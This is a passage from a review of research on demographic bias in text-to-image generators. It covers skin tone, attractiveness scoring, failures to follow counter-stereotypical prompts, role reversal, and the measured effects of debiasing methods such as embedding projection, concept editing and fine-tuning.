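| All stigmatised identities | 66.6 | 57.4 | 8.2 | 4.6 |
| Ethnicity (7 prompts) | 62.2 | 48.9 | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| Disability (11 prompts) | 69.7 | 61.0 | 8.0 | 4.1 |
| Working class or poor | 61.2 | 38.1 | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| No stigma ("a person") | 66.8 | 58.3 | 8.0 | 4.8 |

Wilson and colleagues emphasise that the newer model gave people with stigmatised identities darker skin, but it darkened "a person" by almost as much. In SDXL, stigmatised identities as a whole differed from "a person" by less than one point in skin lightness, and people with disabilities were lighter than this baseline. The model associated dark skin with particular identities. Lightness for someone "working class or poor" was 38.1, 20 points below the baseline, although nothing in the prompt suggested race. That figure comes from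 only 50 pictures, but the difference is large.

Skin tones also became much more uniform from one model to the next, by about as much for "a person" as for the stigmatised identities. The researchers conclude that Stable Diffusion makes ethnic groups more uniform than others. That was true of version 1.5, but in SDXL the ethnic groups varied slightly more than "a person" did. This doesn't contradict AlDahoul and colleagues, who compared each group with people the prompt called White. They also measured whole faces, and two pictures of Middle Eastern men could differ in skin tone but still have the same beard.

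Wilson and colleagues also report that SDXL gave multiracial people dark skin, and compare this to the historical "one-drop rule", which assigned people of mixed ancestry to the lower-status group. They count skin with a lightness of 60 or below as dark. By that standard, SDXL's default "person" is also dark, at 58.3, so falling below the threshold isn't enough to support the comparison.

### Attractiveness in 27 generators

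The largest recent study of within-group defaults, by Alvero and colleagues, measured the attractiveness of generated faces. The researchers gave 27 generators, released between 2022 and 2026, prompts that combined one of 14 racial, ethnic or national labels with "female" or "male" and one of eight occupations. Other prompts left out one of these terms. They scored the resulting 51,300 faces with software trained to predict human ratings of attractiveness. The two main tools were SCUT, trained on ratings by people in China, and MEBeauty, trained on a multi-ethnic set of faces.

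Faces prompted as White scored higher than faces prompted as Nigerian in every generator, on both tools. All 54 differences remained significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. White faces also scored higher than Black faces in all 54 comparisons, and 46 of those differences remained significant after the correction. The gap between White and Black faces was about the same for doctors and lawyers as for cooks and retail workers.

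A scoring tool could produce this result by itself if it simply preferred White faces. To check, Alvero and colleagues applied the tools to photographs of real people. The gap between White and Black faces was 0.23 points on SCUT's scale for photographs and 0.61 for generated faces. On MEBeauty's scale it was 0.38 for photographs and 0.74 for generated faces. They then compared how much each group gained over its own photographs:

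(generated White − photographed White) − (generated Black − photographed Black).

If a tool adds the same bonus to every White face, it appears in both White terms and cancels out. The remaining difference was 0.73 standardised units on SCUT and 0.69 on MEBeauty, so a constant preference for White faces can't explain the gap. The tool could still be less sensitive to improvements in Black faces. If a generator improved both groups by one unit and the tool detected only half the change in Black faces, it would show a false gap of half a unit. This is a real possibility for SCUT, which was trained only on Asian and White faces.

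The researchers also adjusted for apparent age, skin lightness, face fat, image blur and 38 other features, such as make-up and facial hair. After this adjustment, 77% of the White–Black gap remained on SCUT and 99% on MEBeauty, so lighter skin alone doesn't explain the scores. A third tool, which labels celebrity photographs as attractive or not, showed no gap after the full adjustment. But its attractiveness score and the 38 features come from the same model, so the adjustment may have removed part of the effect being measured.

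### Where software and people disagree

A separate group of 550 American adults rated 1,374 of the generated and real faces. Their ratings correlated only moderately with the software's scores, at 0.48 for SCUT and 0.61 for MEBeauty. SCUT narrowly missed the minimum of 0.50 that the researchers had set for it in advance. The comparisons between racial groups in every generator rely on the software's scores, so they are less certain than the finding that people prefer generated faces to photographs. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* reports another experiment in which participants also judged generated faces more attractive than real ones.

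The disagreement is greatest for newer models. The table shows how far each system's faces scored above photographs. The software scores are in standard deviations, averaged over three tools, and people's ratings are in points on a seven-point scale.

| System | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney v6 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Midjourney v7 | 0.77 | 1.57 |
| Midjourney v8 | 0.36 | 1.62 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 1.15 | 2.06 |
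| GPT Image 2 | 0.65 | 1.81 |
| Nano Banana Pro | −0.52 | 0.37 |

Between versions 6 and 8, Midjourney's advantage over photographs more than halved according to the software but grew by two thirds according to people. An auditor who relied on the software alone would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. Alvero and colleagues suggest that software trained on real photographs may miss whatever makes newer generated faces appealing, but they didn't test this.

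### Generated faces in a hiring experiment

To test whether such faces affect how people judge others, Alvero and colleagues asked 570 American adults to rate applicants for a customer service job. All participants first rated the same four applicants, which showed how strict each participant was. They then rated 20 more. Twelve of these were real people shown to every participant. The other eight had ordinary photographs, retouched versions of those photographs or AI-generated faces, depending on the participant's group. The written qualifications did not differ between groups.

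Participants who saw the AI-generated faces judged the twelve real candidates more harshly. They advanced 72.5% of the real candidates to an interview, compared with 77.4% in the group that saw ordinary photographs, and rated them about 0.15 points lower for hireability and 0.17 points lower for trustworthiness on seven-point scales. Retouched photographs did not have this effect. The candidates with AI-generated faces received slightly higher ratings than those with ordinary photographs.

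These effects are modest, and two of the three only just reach significance. The researchers chose generated faces that people had found especially attractive, with an average rating of 5.75 out of seven compared with 2.99 for the ordinary photographs, so typical output might have less effect. The two sets also differed in ethnic composition. The retouching was very light, so its lack of effect doesn't show that AI faces are worse than heavily edited ones. The experiment didn't compare different groups of generated people, so it can't show whether the racial gap in attractiveness harms real candidates from the lower-scoring groups.

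### Stereotypes of White and Western people

Naming a group can also produce stereotypes when the group is usually unmarked. In the personas that Lutz and colleagues collected, words such as "beer", "computer", "stubble" and "outdoor" distinguished White men, and "yoga", "blonde" and "slender" distinguished White women. In the earlier study by Cheng and colleagues, GPT-3.5's White personas contained more words from a list of stereotypes about Black people than its Black personas did, because it often described White people as "tall" and "athletic". Prompt revision flattened depictions of Switzerland and Finland more than those of many poorer countries.

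These cases fit the caption hypothesis better than the claim that models stereotype only marginalised groups. White people are unmarked when nobody mentions their race, but "a White man" is a marked phrase, and writers who use it usually have some reason to bring up whiteness. A shortage of training data would be a poor explanation, since White people are the largest group in the collections that researchers have labelled.

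Models can also portray an unmarked group differently. Wang and colleagues found that aggression scores varied more between models for White personas than for any other group. A comparison against White personas can therefore differ between models because the baseline differs.

### Broader and narrower labels

The label matters even when two labels cover some of the same people. On the main tools that Alvero and colleagues used, faces prompted as Nigerian scored lower than those prompted as Black, Mexican faces lower than Hispanic or Latino ones, and Indian faces lower than South Asian ones. But Korean faces scored higher than East Asian ones, and on MEBeauty they scored highest of all, above White faces. The tools' rankings were much more consistent at the bottom, where all three placed Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian faces.

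Such differences make sense if a label brings in the contexts of the captions that contain it. "Nigerian" and "Black" may both describe a woman in Lagos, but writers use them on different occasions and for different readers. An audit that tests only "Black" would miss what a model adds for "Nigerian".

Broad labels also have defaults. Ghosh and Caliskan found that Stable Diffusion 2.1's images of "a person from Asia" looked most like a person from Japan and least like one from Bangladesh, while its images of "a person from Africa" looked most like an Ethiopian and least like an Egyptian. Images of "a person from Oceania" scored 0.77 for similarity to an Australian and 0.31 to a Papua New Guinean. Population alone can't explain these defaults, because India and China each have many times more people than Japan, and Nigeria has more than Ethiopia.

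## Whether spelling out the attributes works

If a generator keeps drawing men for "a surgeon", the obvious remedy is to ask for a female surgeon. Given the prompt "a female surgeon operating on a male patient", the generator has to draw a woman and make her the surgeon. It also has to choose her age, build, clothes and expression, and it may fall back on stereotypes for these even when it gets both people right. A model can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the others, so it helps to check separately whether the named trait appears, whether it is given to the right person, and how the model fills in the traits the prompt still leaves out.

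### Early prompts that contradicted a stereotype

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) argued early and forcefully in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* that careful prompting doesn't remove stereotypes. They tested the Stable Diffusion and DALL-E versions available then, so their results describe older models.

The researchers began with prompts that named no group and made 100 pictures for each. By their measure, 99% of the software developers in Stable Diffusion's pictures were white, compared with 56% of software developers in the United States, and all the housekeepers, nurses and flight attendants were female. To classify the pictures, they averaged the CLIP embeddings of real photographs for each group and assigned every generated picture to the nearest average. This method always returns one of the available groups, however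 poor the match, so human raters might have given less extreme figures. The researchers also compared pictures of household objects with pictures of the same objects "in North America", "in Asia" and "in Africa". For 99% of front doors and 96% of kitchens, the picture made without naming a region was closest to the North American one.

They then wrote prompts that contradicted the stereotypes. "A poor person" had produced faces with dark skin, so they asked for "a white poor person". Most of the faces still had darker skin, now with features such as blue eyes. Many pictures of "a white terrorist" had the long beards that Americans associate with Middle Eastern men. When they asked for an African man with a "fancy house" or a "mansion", Stable Diffusion still drew a simple hut or a broken structure. When they described the man as wealthy, the house stayed the same but he wore a suit.

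Bianchi and colleagues took the suit as a sign that the model equates wealth with the West. The house is better evidence, since a suit is ordinary business dress in Lagos or Nairobi too. Bianchi and colleagues also pointed out that a Google image search for an African man and his mansion found a matching photograph, so such photographs existed on the web.

These examples show that explicit prompts could fail, but not how often. The researchers showed a few random pictures for most of the contradicting prompts and reported no success rates. The wording "a white poor person" is also unusual, and "a poor white person" might have worked better. Their conclusion that the model is "fundamentally unable" to separate poverty from Blackness is stronger than a handful of prompts can support.

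### Named traits that fail to appear

Dai and colleagues later measured the failure rate. Each of their 1,831 selected scenes has a neutral prompt, one that adds the stereotyped trait and one that adds its opposite. For example, "a mover helping with relocation" becomes "a man mover" or "a woman mover". They again used Qwen-Image to make three pictures for each prompt and a vision-language model to judge them.

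Requests for the stereotyped trait succeeded in 72.0% of pictures and requests for the opposite in 48.1%. The difference was larger in scenes with a strong default, where all three neutral pictures showed the stereotype. In those scenes, requests for the stereotype succeeded 97% of the time and requests for the opposite 54%. Qwen-Image drew a man in every picture the researchers sampled for "a woman mover helping with relocation".

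Part of this gap follows from how the researchers grouped the scenes. If the judge identified a man in all three neutral pictures, Qwen-Image could draw a man in that scene and the judge could recognise him, so a request for a man was almost certain to succeed. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the opposite trait. Some traits are also hard to draw. One scene contrasts an "intimidating" army commander with a "kind and compassionate" one, and a failure there isn't comparable to a failure to draw a woman. Requests for the opposite trait also succeeded more often in scenes with a default (about 53%) than in scenes without one (about 38%), so a strong default did not by itself lower the success rate.

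The kind of failure did change. In the scenes with the strongest defaults, 31.0% of the pictures showed the stereotyped trait although the prompt had asked for its opposite, compared with 2.8% in scenes without a default. Stable Diffusion 3 did worse, at 47.6% and 4.1%. These rates apply only to the selected scenes, but they show that a strong default can override a trait stated in the prompt.

Naming the trait usually still had a large effect. Twelve people rated pictures from 100 of the scenes for stereotyping on a scale from 0 to 5. Pictures from neutral requests averaged 3.17, those from stereotyped requests 3.78, and those from requests for the opposite of the stereotype 1.60.

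The wording of a prompt can matter as much as whether it names a group. Vonderhaar, Taylor and colleagues, in *Exclusive Flux* (2025), asked for photographs of "a romantic couple" in 30 wordings and made 160 pictures for each. They sorted the couples by how the people looked, and the table shows some of the results. The remaining pictures showed someone the researchers read as non-binary, or the wrong number of people.

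| Wording | Two women | Two men | A woman and a man |
|---|---|---|---|
| "romantic couple" | 3.1% | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| "romantic couple at a Pride Parade" | 10.6% | 6.9% | 75.0% |
| "gay couple" | 0.0% | 79.4% | 17.5% |
| "lesbian couple" | 74.4% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| "couple of two female-presenting people" | 74.4% | 0.0% | 23.8% |
| "couple of two male-presenting people" | 0.6% | 48.8% | 48.1% |
| "queer couple" | 0.6% | 35.6% | 57.5% |
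| "same-sex couple" | 5.0% | 8.8% | 82.5% |
| "non-heterosexual couple" | 2.5% | 4.4% | 92.5% |

"Gay" and "lesbian" worked about three times in four. "Non-heterosexual" had almost no effect, and the difference from the plain prompt could be chance. Captions probably contain "gay couple" and "lesbian couple" far more often than "non-heterosexual couple", and the model may have processed "heterosexual" without the "non-". Most pictures for "same-sex" were pornographic and showed a woman and a man, presumably because of the word "sex". A user who chooses a formal term out of politeness may therefore get a worse result than one who uses the everyday word.

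A picture of a woman and a man can fit a prompt for a "queer" or "non-binary" couple. A queer couple can consist of a bisexual woman and her boyfriend, and a non-binary person can look like a man or a woman to a stranger. The researchers counted 85.6% of the "non-binary" couples as heterosexual, but that figure therefore reflects the labels as much as the model. "Gay", "lesbian" and "same-sex" are better tests because they rule out a couple made up of a woman and a man.

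Some of the couples had the right genders but a stereotyped appearance. Across all the prompts, 54.4% of the men in gay couples were partly or fully nude, compared with 14.7% of the men in heterosexual couples. In 96.9% of the lesbian couples, both women were conventionally feminine. So even when the model got the named trait right, it filled in the others from its defaults for the group.

Vonderhaar and colleagues present these as results for Flux, but they used Fluxmania V, a modified version that a user uploaded to the model-sharing site CivitAI. That user's changes could explain some of the nudity and possibly some of the missed requests, so the original Flux models may behave differently.

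### The right traits on the wrong person

In 2023, the global health researchers Arsenii Alenichev, Koen Peeters and Patricia Kingori tried to reverse a familiar charity image, in which a white doctor treats suffering Black children. They asked Midjourney 5.1 for Black African doctors or traditional healers caring for sick white children. According to the Ethox Centre at the University of Oxford, they got hundreds of pictures that repeated the cliché. The prompt "Black African doctor is helping poor and sick White children, photojournalism" produced a picture of a white doctor helping Black children.

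That picture contains everything the prompt named (a doctor, children, a Black person and a white person), so an automated check for those four things would have passed it. The error is in binding, the researchers' term for matching each trait to the right person.

DALL-E made a similar mistake in one example from Bianchi and colleagues. For "a disabled woman leading a meeting", it drew visibly disabled people who seemed to be listening to someone else. The problem disappeared when the researchers replaced "disabled" with "blonde", so DALL-E could draw a woman leading a meeting.

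Malakouti and Kovashka's *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) studied this kind of reversal with simpler scenes. Its benchmark covers ten actions, such as chasing, feeding and carrying, each in a common direction ("cat chasing mouse") and a rare one ("mouse chasing cat"). They report that models including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and DALL-E 3 consistently drew the common direction when the prompt asked for the rare one, which they call "role collapse". A survey of the field, *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), cites an example with people, in which the prompt "boy feeding woman" produced a woman feeding a boy.

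Malakouti and Kovashka propose that models fail to draw a mouse chasing a cat because the opposite scene is common. On their account, the training data contains so many pictures of cats chasing mice that any prompt combining the three words biases the model towards that scene. The usual explanation is that the training data contains too few examples of the rare scene, but the models could draw a mouse chasing a boy, which must also be rare. Few pictures show a boy chasing a mouse, so a prompt for a mouse chasing a boy doesn't trigger the same bias.

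To test this, they used DALL-E 3 to make pictures of a mouse chasing other things and of other characters chasing a cat. They then trained SDXL on these pictures without showing it a mouse chasing a cat. Human raters preferred SDXL's pictures to those from existing methods more than 78% of the time. When they instead trained SDXL directly on DALL-E 3's pictures of both scenes, it kept favouring the more common one, a cat chasing a mouse. DALL-E 3 also tends to reverse the rare scenes, so some of these training examples may have been wrong, which makes the comparison less conclusive.

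The explanation fits the Midjourney case well. Aid campaigns have produced many pictures of white doctors with Black children, and the reversed prompt uses nearly the same words. If the explanation is right, Midjourney 5.1 should have had much less trouble with a Black doctor and Black patients, or with white children and no doctor in the picture. Comparing these prompts would help separate a general problem with showing Black doctors from a problem with showing them alongside white children.

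A swap can also come from the order of the names in the prompt rather than from a stereotype. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) documents image edits in which a model swapped who did what for this reason. One of its examples is "The camel is looking up and the horse is looking down", and nobody has strong expectations about which animal looks up. A fair test of social roles should therefore describe each scene in both orders, for example with "a Black doctor treating white children" and "white children with the Black doctor who is treating them".

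Researchers have found ways to improve their chances of getting a scene with reversed roles. *Seeing vs. Believing* (2026) used a language model to expand each reversed sentence into a detailed visual description, then gave that description to Gemini's image model. *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) found that DALL-E 3 followed prompts such as "a rabbit chasing a tiger" more often in its "vivid" style than in its "natural" one. Reversing the roles also triggered new content-policy warnings, and the researchers had to reword 15 of their 75 prompts.

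### Later pictures of aid in Africa

Work on global health images since 2023 has mostly returned to prompts that leave race open. *The elephant in the room* (Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues, 2024) used the prompt "doctors help children in Africa". Midjourney 5.1 drew white doctors in one picture and an elephant as the doctor in another. The commentary argues that the elephant is a predictable product of decades of films, tourist advertising and charity appeals, and that correcting datasets would bring only short-term comfort while those real images remain. It reports two pictures and no counts, so its value is in the historical argument.

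The same problem has since reached aid organisations. Down (2025) reported in *AI-generated 'poverty porn' fake images being used by aid agencies* that generated pictures of extreme poverty were filling stock photo sites and that leading health charities increasingly used them, partly because of concerns over cost and consent. Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues (2025) named the trend "poverty porn 2.0" in *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era*, an editorial in *The Lancet Global Health*.

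In December 2025, a newer generator produced much the same cliché. According to The Guardian's *Google's AI Nano Banana Pro accused of generating racialised 'white saviour' visuals*, someone entered "volunteer helps children in Africa" tens of times. All but two of the pictures showed a white woman surrounded by Black children, often with grass-roofed huts behind them. Some included the logos of large charities, which the prompt hadn't mentioned.

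This is good evidence that a current system still has the default, but the prompt never named the volunteer's race. Nano Banana Pro might well draw a Black volunteer if asked, and it may or may not be able to draw a Black doctor with white patients. The Midjourney failures of 2023 therefore don't show how current generators respond to explicit requests.

### Asking for variety, or for no gender at all

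A user can also ask for variety instead of naming one group. In 2022, Bansal and colleagues tested "ethical interventions", phrases added to a prompt to broaden the range of genders, skin colours and cultures shown. Bianchi and colleagues added one of these phrases, "from diverse cultures", to Stable Diffusion prompts, and the pictures of software developers and flight attendants became more diverse. But when they added it to "an exotic person" and "a terrorist" and generated 100 pictures for each, the pictures still showed mainly darker skin and features that the researchers associated with non-white and Middle Eastern people. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the model associates "diverse cultures" with cultures other than white American ones.

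Like the vaguer automatic rewrites, the phrase doesn't specify who should appear in each picture. If it changed a set of developers from all white to all Asian, the default race would be different, but the pictures would be no more diverse.

A user can also choose gender-neutral wording instead of specifying a gender, which matters most in languages with grammatical gender. In German, *Lehrer* can mean a male teacher or any teacher, just as Jakobson found that the Russian word for donkey can mean a male donkey or any donkey. *Lehrerin* means a female teacher, and *Lehrkraft* (roughly "teaching professional") doesn't specify gender. A user who writes *Lehrkraft* removes a possible hint that the teacher is a man.

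But neutral wording still leaves the person's gender unspecified. The English words "engineer" and "mechanic" are already neutral, yet generators have drawn almost only men for them. Neutral words may help where the masculine form itself causes part of the skew, but they can't be expected to remove the rest. They may also be rare in captions, in which case a model could have as much trouble with them as Fluxmania had with "non-heterosexual". Urman and colleagues cite research, including Friedrich and colleagues (2025), that found generators respond differently to different languages, so a wording that helps in German may not help in Spanish or Arabic.

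### The case that naming a trait now works

Explicit requests probably work most of the time when they specify one visible trait for one person. Even Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022, matched the stated gender 98.4% of the time when Seshadri and colleagues used training captions as prompts. Having language models write visible traits into prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5 also greatly changed who appeared in the images.

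Newer generators follow prompts more closely. Dai and colleagues found that pictures matched their neutral prompts 77.9% of the time for Stable Diffusion 3, 87.5% for Qwen-Image, 98.2% for Nano Banana 2 and 99.6% for GPT Image 2. The explicit requests that failed so often were tested only on the two weaker models. The other failures above come from systems released in 2022 or 2023, from prompts about animals chasing each other, or from a user's variant of Flux. This suggests that the belief that generators ignore counter-stereotypical requests is mostly based on how older models behaved.

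This is a reasonable argument for simple portraits, and someone who asks a leading generator for a female surgeon should expect to get one. It is weaker for complicated scenes, because a generator can follow neutral prompts almost perfectly and still fail when a request contradicts its default. GPT Image 2 also scored the highest of the four on stereotyping in those same neutral scenes. The matching rate came from a vision-language model's judgement of the whole picture, and Malakouti and Kovashka found that such overall scores often miss reversed roles, so they added narrower questions such as "Is the mouse behind the cat?" Running the two explicit prompts for each scene through GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, and having people check the roles, would largely answer the question.

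High success rates for single traits can also hide failures on prompts that specify several. If a generator gets each trait right 98.4% of the time and the errors are independent, it will get all the traits right 92% of the time for a prompt with five traits, and 85% of the time for a prompt with five traits for each of two people. Generating the image again solves this if the errors are random, but it doesn't help with a prompt like "a woman mover", for which Qwen-Image kept drawing a man.

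### Who has to do the naming

Even if explicit requests always worked, users would first have to notice that something was missing. Someone who asks for a romantic couple and gets a woman and a man has no reason to object, and can't tell from one picture that nearly all the others would look the same. An aid worker who types "volunteer helps children in Africa" and gets what looks like a familiar charity photograph may publish it. Smith and colleagues call added descriptors a "superficial patch" that shifts the burden of fairness to the user. Vonderhaar and colleagues add that the users who know which words to try are likely to be allies of the community already.

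Some users also have to spell out more than others. GPT Image 1.5 drew men in 92% of Balestri's pictures of "an individual". At that rate, a user who wanted a man would get one in the first or second picture without mentioning gender, while a user who wanted a woman would need 12 or 13 pictures on average, and so in practice has to write "woman". Adding the word may then change her clothes, her age and the room she is in, because the model also has defaults for how it draws women, and the user may have to specify those details as well.

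If people leave the same kinds of details out of prompts as they do out of speech, their prompts will repeat the selective marking found in captions. Users will write "woman" when they want a picture of a woman more often than they write "man" when they want a picture of a man, and the pictures made from "an individual" will still mostly show men. A developer who later trained a model on those prompts and pictures would teach it the same default again, even though every user had received the picture they wanted.

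## Whether debiasing methods work reliably

Developers can also try to change the default so that users don't have to specify every trait. Debiasing is any change to a model or its inputs that is meant to move the default distribution towards a chosen target. Researchers have tried it at nearly every stage, from the training images to the final sampling steps. Most of the methods with detailed results date from 2023 and were tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5 or 2.1. Those results are now out of date, but newer methods still build on the earlier ones.

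For gender, one measure makes many of the results comparable. The imbalance for a prompt is

|share of men − share of women|,

which is 0 for an even split and 1 if everyone has the same gender. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, found an average imbalance of 0.67 for 50 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which means that about 84% of the figures for a typical occupation had the same gender. They made 60 pictures per prompt, and at that number even a perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.10 by chance.

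### Rebalancing the training data

The most direct remedy is to change the mixture of people in the training data, by adding, removing or reweighting images, and then train the model again. OpenAI's reweighting of its filtered data was a limited version of this, since it only restored the mixture from before filtering. Smith and colleagues note that full retraining is often too expensive and that curation alone may make a model generalise less well. The effects can also be hard to predict. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) cites a case in which removing toxic content introduced new biases.

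Adding training pictures of an underrepresented group may also do little for unmarked prompts if the captions name the group. Researchers seem to have tested this kind of rebalancing much less than changes to finished models, so it is unclear how well it would work.

### Removing gender from the text embedding

Changing the text encoder's output is much cheaper. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, began with the embeddings of phrases such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female". If these are the columns of a matrix A, and I is the identity matrix, then multiplying a prompt's embedding by

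P₀ = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

removes everything in it that lies along those columns.

For image generation they used a milder version without P₀, because they wanted to balance the gender information instead of deleting it. They collected pairs of prompts such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor", with embeddings zᵢ and zⱼ, and changed a prompt's embedding z₀ to

z* = [I + (λ/|S|) Σ (zᵢ − zⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ)ᵀ]⁻¹ z₀,

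where S is the set of pairs and λ sets the strength. This shrinks the embedding in the directions in which the pairs differ. Suppose gender takes up a single dimension, with "male doctor" at 1, "female doctor" at −1 and "doctor" at 0.3. The pair differs by 2, so with one pair and λ = 1, every value shrinks by a factor of 1 + 2² = 5, and "doctor" moves from 0.3 to 0.06.

The researchers calculated the matrix from 80 professions and tested it on 20 others in Stable Diffusion 2.1, with 100 pictures for each. Converted to the measure above, their gender imbalance score fell from 0.58 to 0.50, which means the typical majority shrank from 79% to 75%. Their score for racial imbalance fell from 0.528 to 0.455. These improvements are small given that the matrix removed about 70% of the difference between the male and female embeddings for those 20 professions. The remaining difference may still influence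 the gender shown in the pictures, or the image model may have a default of its own.

The method's effect also depends heavily on the model. When Shen and colleagues tried it with one of their own prompt templates, the imbalance fell from 0.67 to 0.49 in Stable Diffusion 2.1 but rose from 0.67 to 0.99 in version 1.5, where the images for nearly every occupation then showed a single gender.

Applying the matrix to every prompt also weakens requests that do state a gender. In the example above, "male doctor" and "female doctor" shrink to 0.2 and −0.2. A successor, *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026), addresses this problem. It reports balanced genders for neutral prompts, and fewer wrong pictures than earlier methods for prompts that name a gender. But the test again used Stable Diffusion 2.1, a model from 2022. *Embedding Arithmetic*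 (2026) is another method that needs no further training.

### Editing the layers that read the prompt

Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers multiply the embedding of each word in the prompt, c, by learned matrices. Unified Concept Editing replaces such a matrix, W_old, with the matrix W that minimises

Σ ‖Wcᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σ ‖Wcⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖².

The left-hand sum covers the concepts to change, such as "doctor", and the right-hand sum covers concepts that should stay the same. The desired new output for a concept is

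v* = W_old(c + α₁a₁ + … + αₚaₚ),

where the a's are the embeddings of attributes such as "female" and the α's set how strongly to add each one. The minimum has an exact solution, so the calculation takes less than a minute once the desired outputs are known.

To find the right strengths, the algorithm generates test pictures, uses CLIP to count the men and women in them, and adjusts the α's until a profession's gender split is within five percentage points of the target. It then protects that profession while it edits the others, because an edit to "doctor" can also change "teacher".

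Gandikota and colleagues tested their edited model with 250 pictures for each of the 35 professions they had edited. The average imbalance fell from 0.67 to 0.22, which means the typical majority shrank from 84% to 61%. That is still 11 points from an even split, more than twice the algorithm's tolerance, perhaps because later edits disturbed earlier ones. They judged the effect on race only by eye because they considered automatic labels too unreliable.

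An independent test of Unified Concept Editing was much less favourable. Shen and colleagues used the method to edit Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 37 occupations from the original work, then tested the model on 50 mostly different ones. The imbalance fell only from 0.67 to 0.59. The method therefore seems to correct the occupations used in the edit but do little for others.

### Fine-tuning towards a target

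Shen and colleagues trained the model further on its own output. In each round, the model generates a batch of pictures for one prompt, and a classifier estimates how likely each figure is to look male or female. The algorithm then samples random labels from the target distribution and assigns them to the pictures in the way that requires the least change. If eight of ten plumbers look like men and five of the labels are "woman", the three men who look most like women get the label "woman".

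Averaging over many such draws gives each picture xᵢ a most likely label yᵢ and a confidence cᵢ. Training then reduces the loss

L = (1/N) Σ 1[cᵢ ≥ C] × CE(h(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where N is the number of pictures, h(xᵢ) is the classifier's estimate, and CE is the cross-entropy, which grows as the estimate moves away from the label. The term 1[cᵢ ≥ C] leaves out pictures whose confidence is below a threshold C, which was 0.8 for gender. Other terms penalise unrealistic faces and pictures that stray too far from the original model's.

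The researchers used 1,000 occupations to train a small add-on for the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Training took about 48 hours on eight data-centre graphics processors. The table compares the gender results of the methods covered so far.

| Method and test | Gender imbalance before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changed text embeddings, 20 new professions (Chuang and colleagues) | 0.58 | 0.50 |
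| Unified Concept Editing, 35 edited professions (Gandikota and colleagues) | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Unified Concept Editing, 50 mostly new occupations (Shen and colleagues) | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Fine-tuning for gender, 50 new occupations (Shen and colleagues) | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Fine-tuning for gender and race, 50 new occupations (Shen and colleagues) | 0.67 | 0.16 |

Fine-tuning is the only one of these methods that greatly improved results for occupations left out of the training. The pictures also matched their prompts as well as before fine-tuning, as measured by CLIP. The lead researcher looked at pictures for 19 prompts from real users and noticed some unnatural skin, noisier cartoons and a poorer likeness of Snoop Dogg, though this was one person's impression of a small set.

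Shen and colleagues found a more serious problem when they fine-tuned the image network instead of the text encoder. In some of the resulting pictures, the classifier labelled a figure as one gender when the lead researcher saw the other. Any method that trains against a classifier can learn to change the classifier's labels without changing what people see, so the researchers recommend changing the text encoder.

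### Steering a picture while it forms

*Fair Diffusion* (2023) works during sampling and doesn't change the model's weights. If the prompt contains an occupation from a prepared list, the method picks a gender at random for each picture, according to the target shares, and steers the unfinished picture towards that gender.

The resulting distribution depends on how often the steering succeeds. If the method steers toward women half the time and succeeds in 80% of those cases, but always succeeds when steering toward men, 40% of the figures will be women. An occupation that isn't on the method's list keeps its old default.

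*FairGen* (2025) develops this approach and can aim for any distribution the developer specifies. According to Smith and colleagues, it examines the unfinished picture and corrects it when it drifts towards a biased result. They warn that such corrections slow generation considerably by adding calculations at each step. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) also works while the picture forms, guided by CLIP.

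Interpretability tools offer another way to intervene at this stage. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) introduces DiffLens, which uses a sparse autoencoder to translate a layer's activations into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. DiffLens looks for the features that produce a bias and strengthens or weakens them. Zaleska and colleagues relied on a similar idea when they adjusted self-attention in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and brought its output close to an even gender split.

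In an independent test by Plitsis and colleagues, DiffLens overcorrected. On the occupation prompts that Shen and colleagues had used for testing, the share of men among the generated figures fell from 53% with the original model to 31% with DiffLens. The white share fell from 77% to 46%, and the Black share rose from 10% to 40%. If the remaining figures were all Asian or Indian, the classifier's other two categories, their combined share barely changed, from 13% to 14%.

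### Unfamiliar prompts, other traits and named groups

Shen and colleagues' debiasing method worked less well on captions from the web than on the template used to train the model. On template prompts such as "a photo of the face of a geologist, a person", fine-tuning for both gender and race reduced the gender imbalance by 76% and the racial imbalance by 79%. Users don't write prompts like that, so the researchers also tested the model on 40 captions from web images, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting". There the reductions were 47% and 23%. (The 47% figure assumes that a printed starting value of 1.60, which is impossible on this scale, should be 0.60.) For "portrait of a flamenco dancer", the gender imbalance fell only from 0.76 to 0.59.

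Adding more kinds of prompts to the training set helps only partly. Training on sports as well reduced the gender imbalance for new sports from 0.56 to 0.37. The resulting model also seemed more likely to draw faces that blended male and female features.

Reducing bias in one trait doesn't reduce it in others, and may increase it. Racial imbalance was 0.44 after fine-tuning only for gender, up from 0.42, and gender imbalance was 0.74 after fine-tuning only for race, up from 0.67. After fine-tuning for both, the share of people who looked 40 or older fell from 20.2% to 14.7%, although age was not a target. These changes are modest compared with the differences between occupations, so chance may account for some of them, but a developer who checks only the targeted traits would miss them. When the researchers added a target of 25% older people, the model reached 24.8% on average without losing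 the improvements in gender and race.

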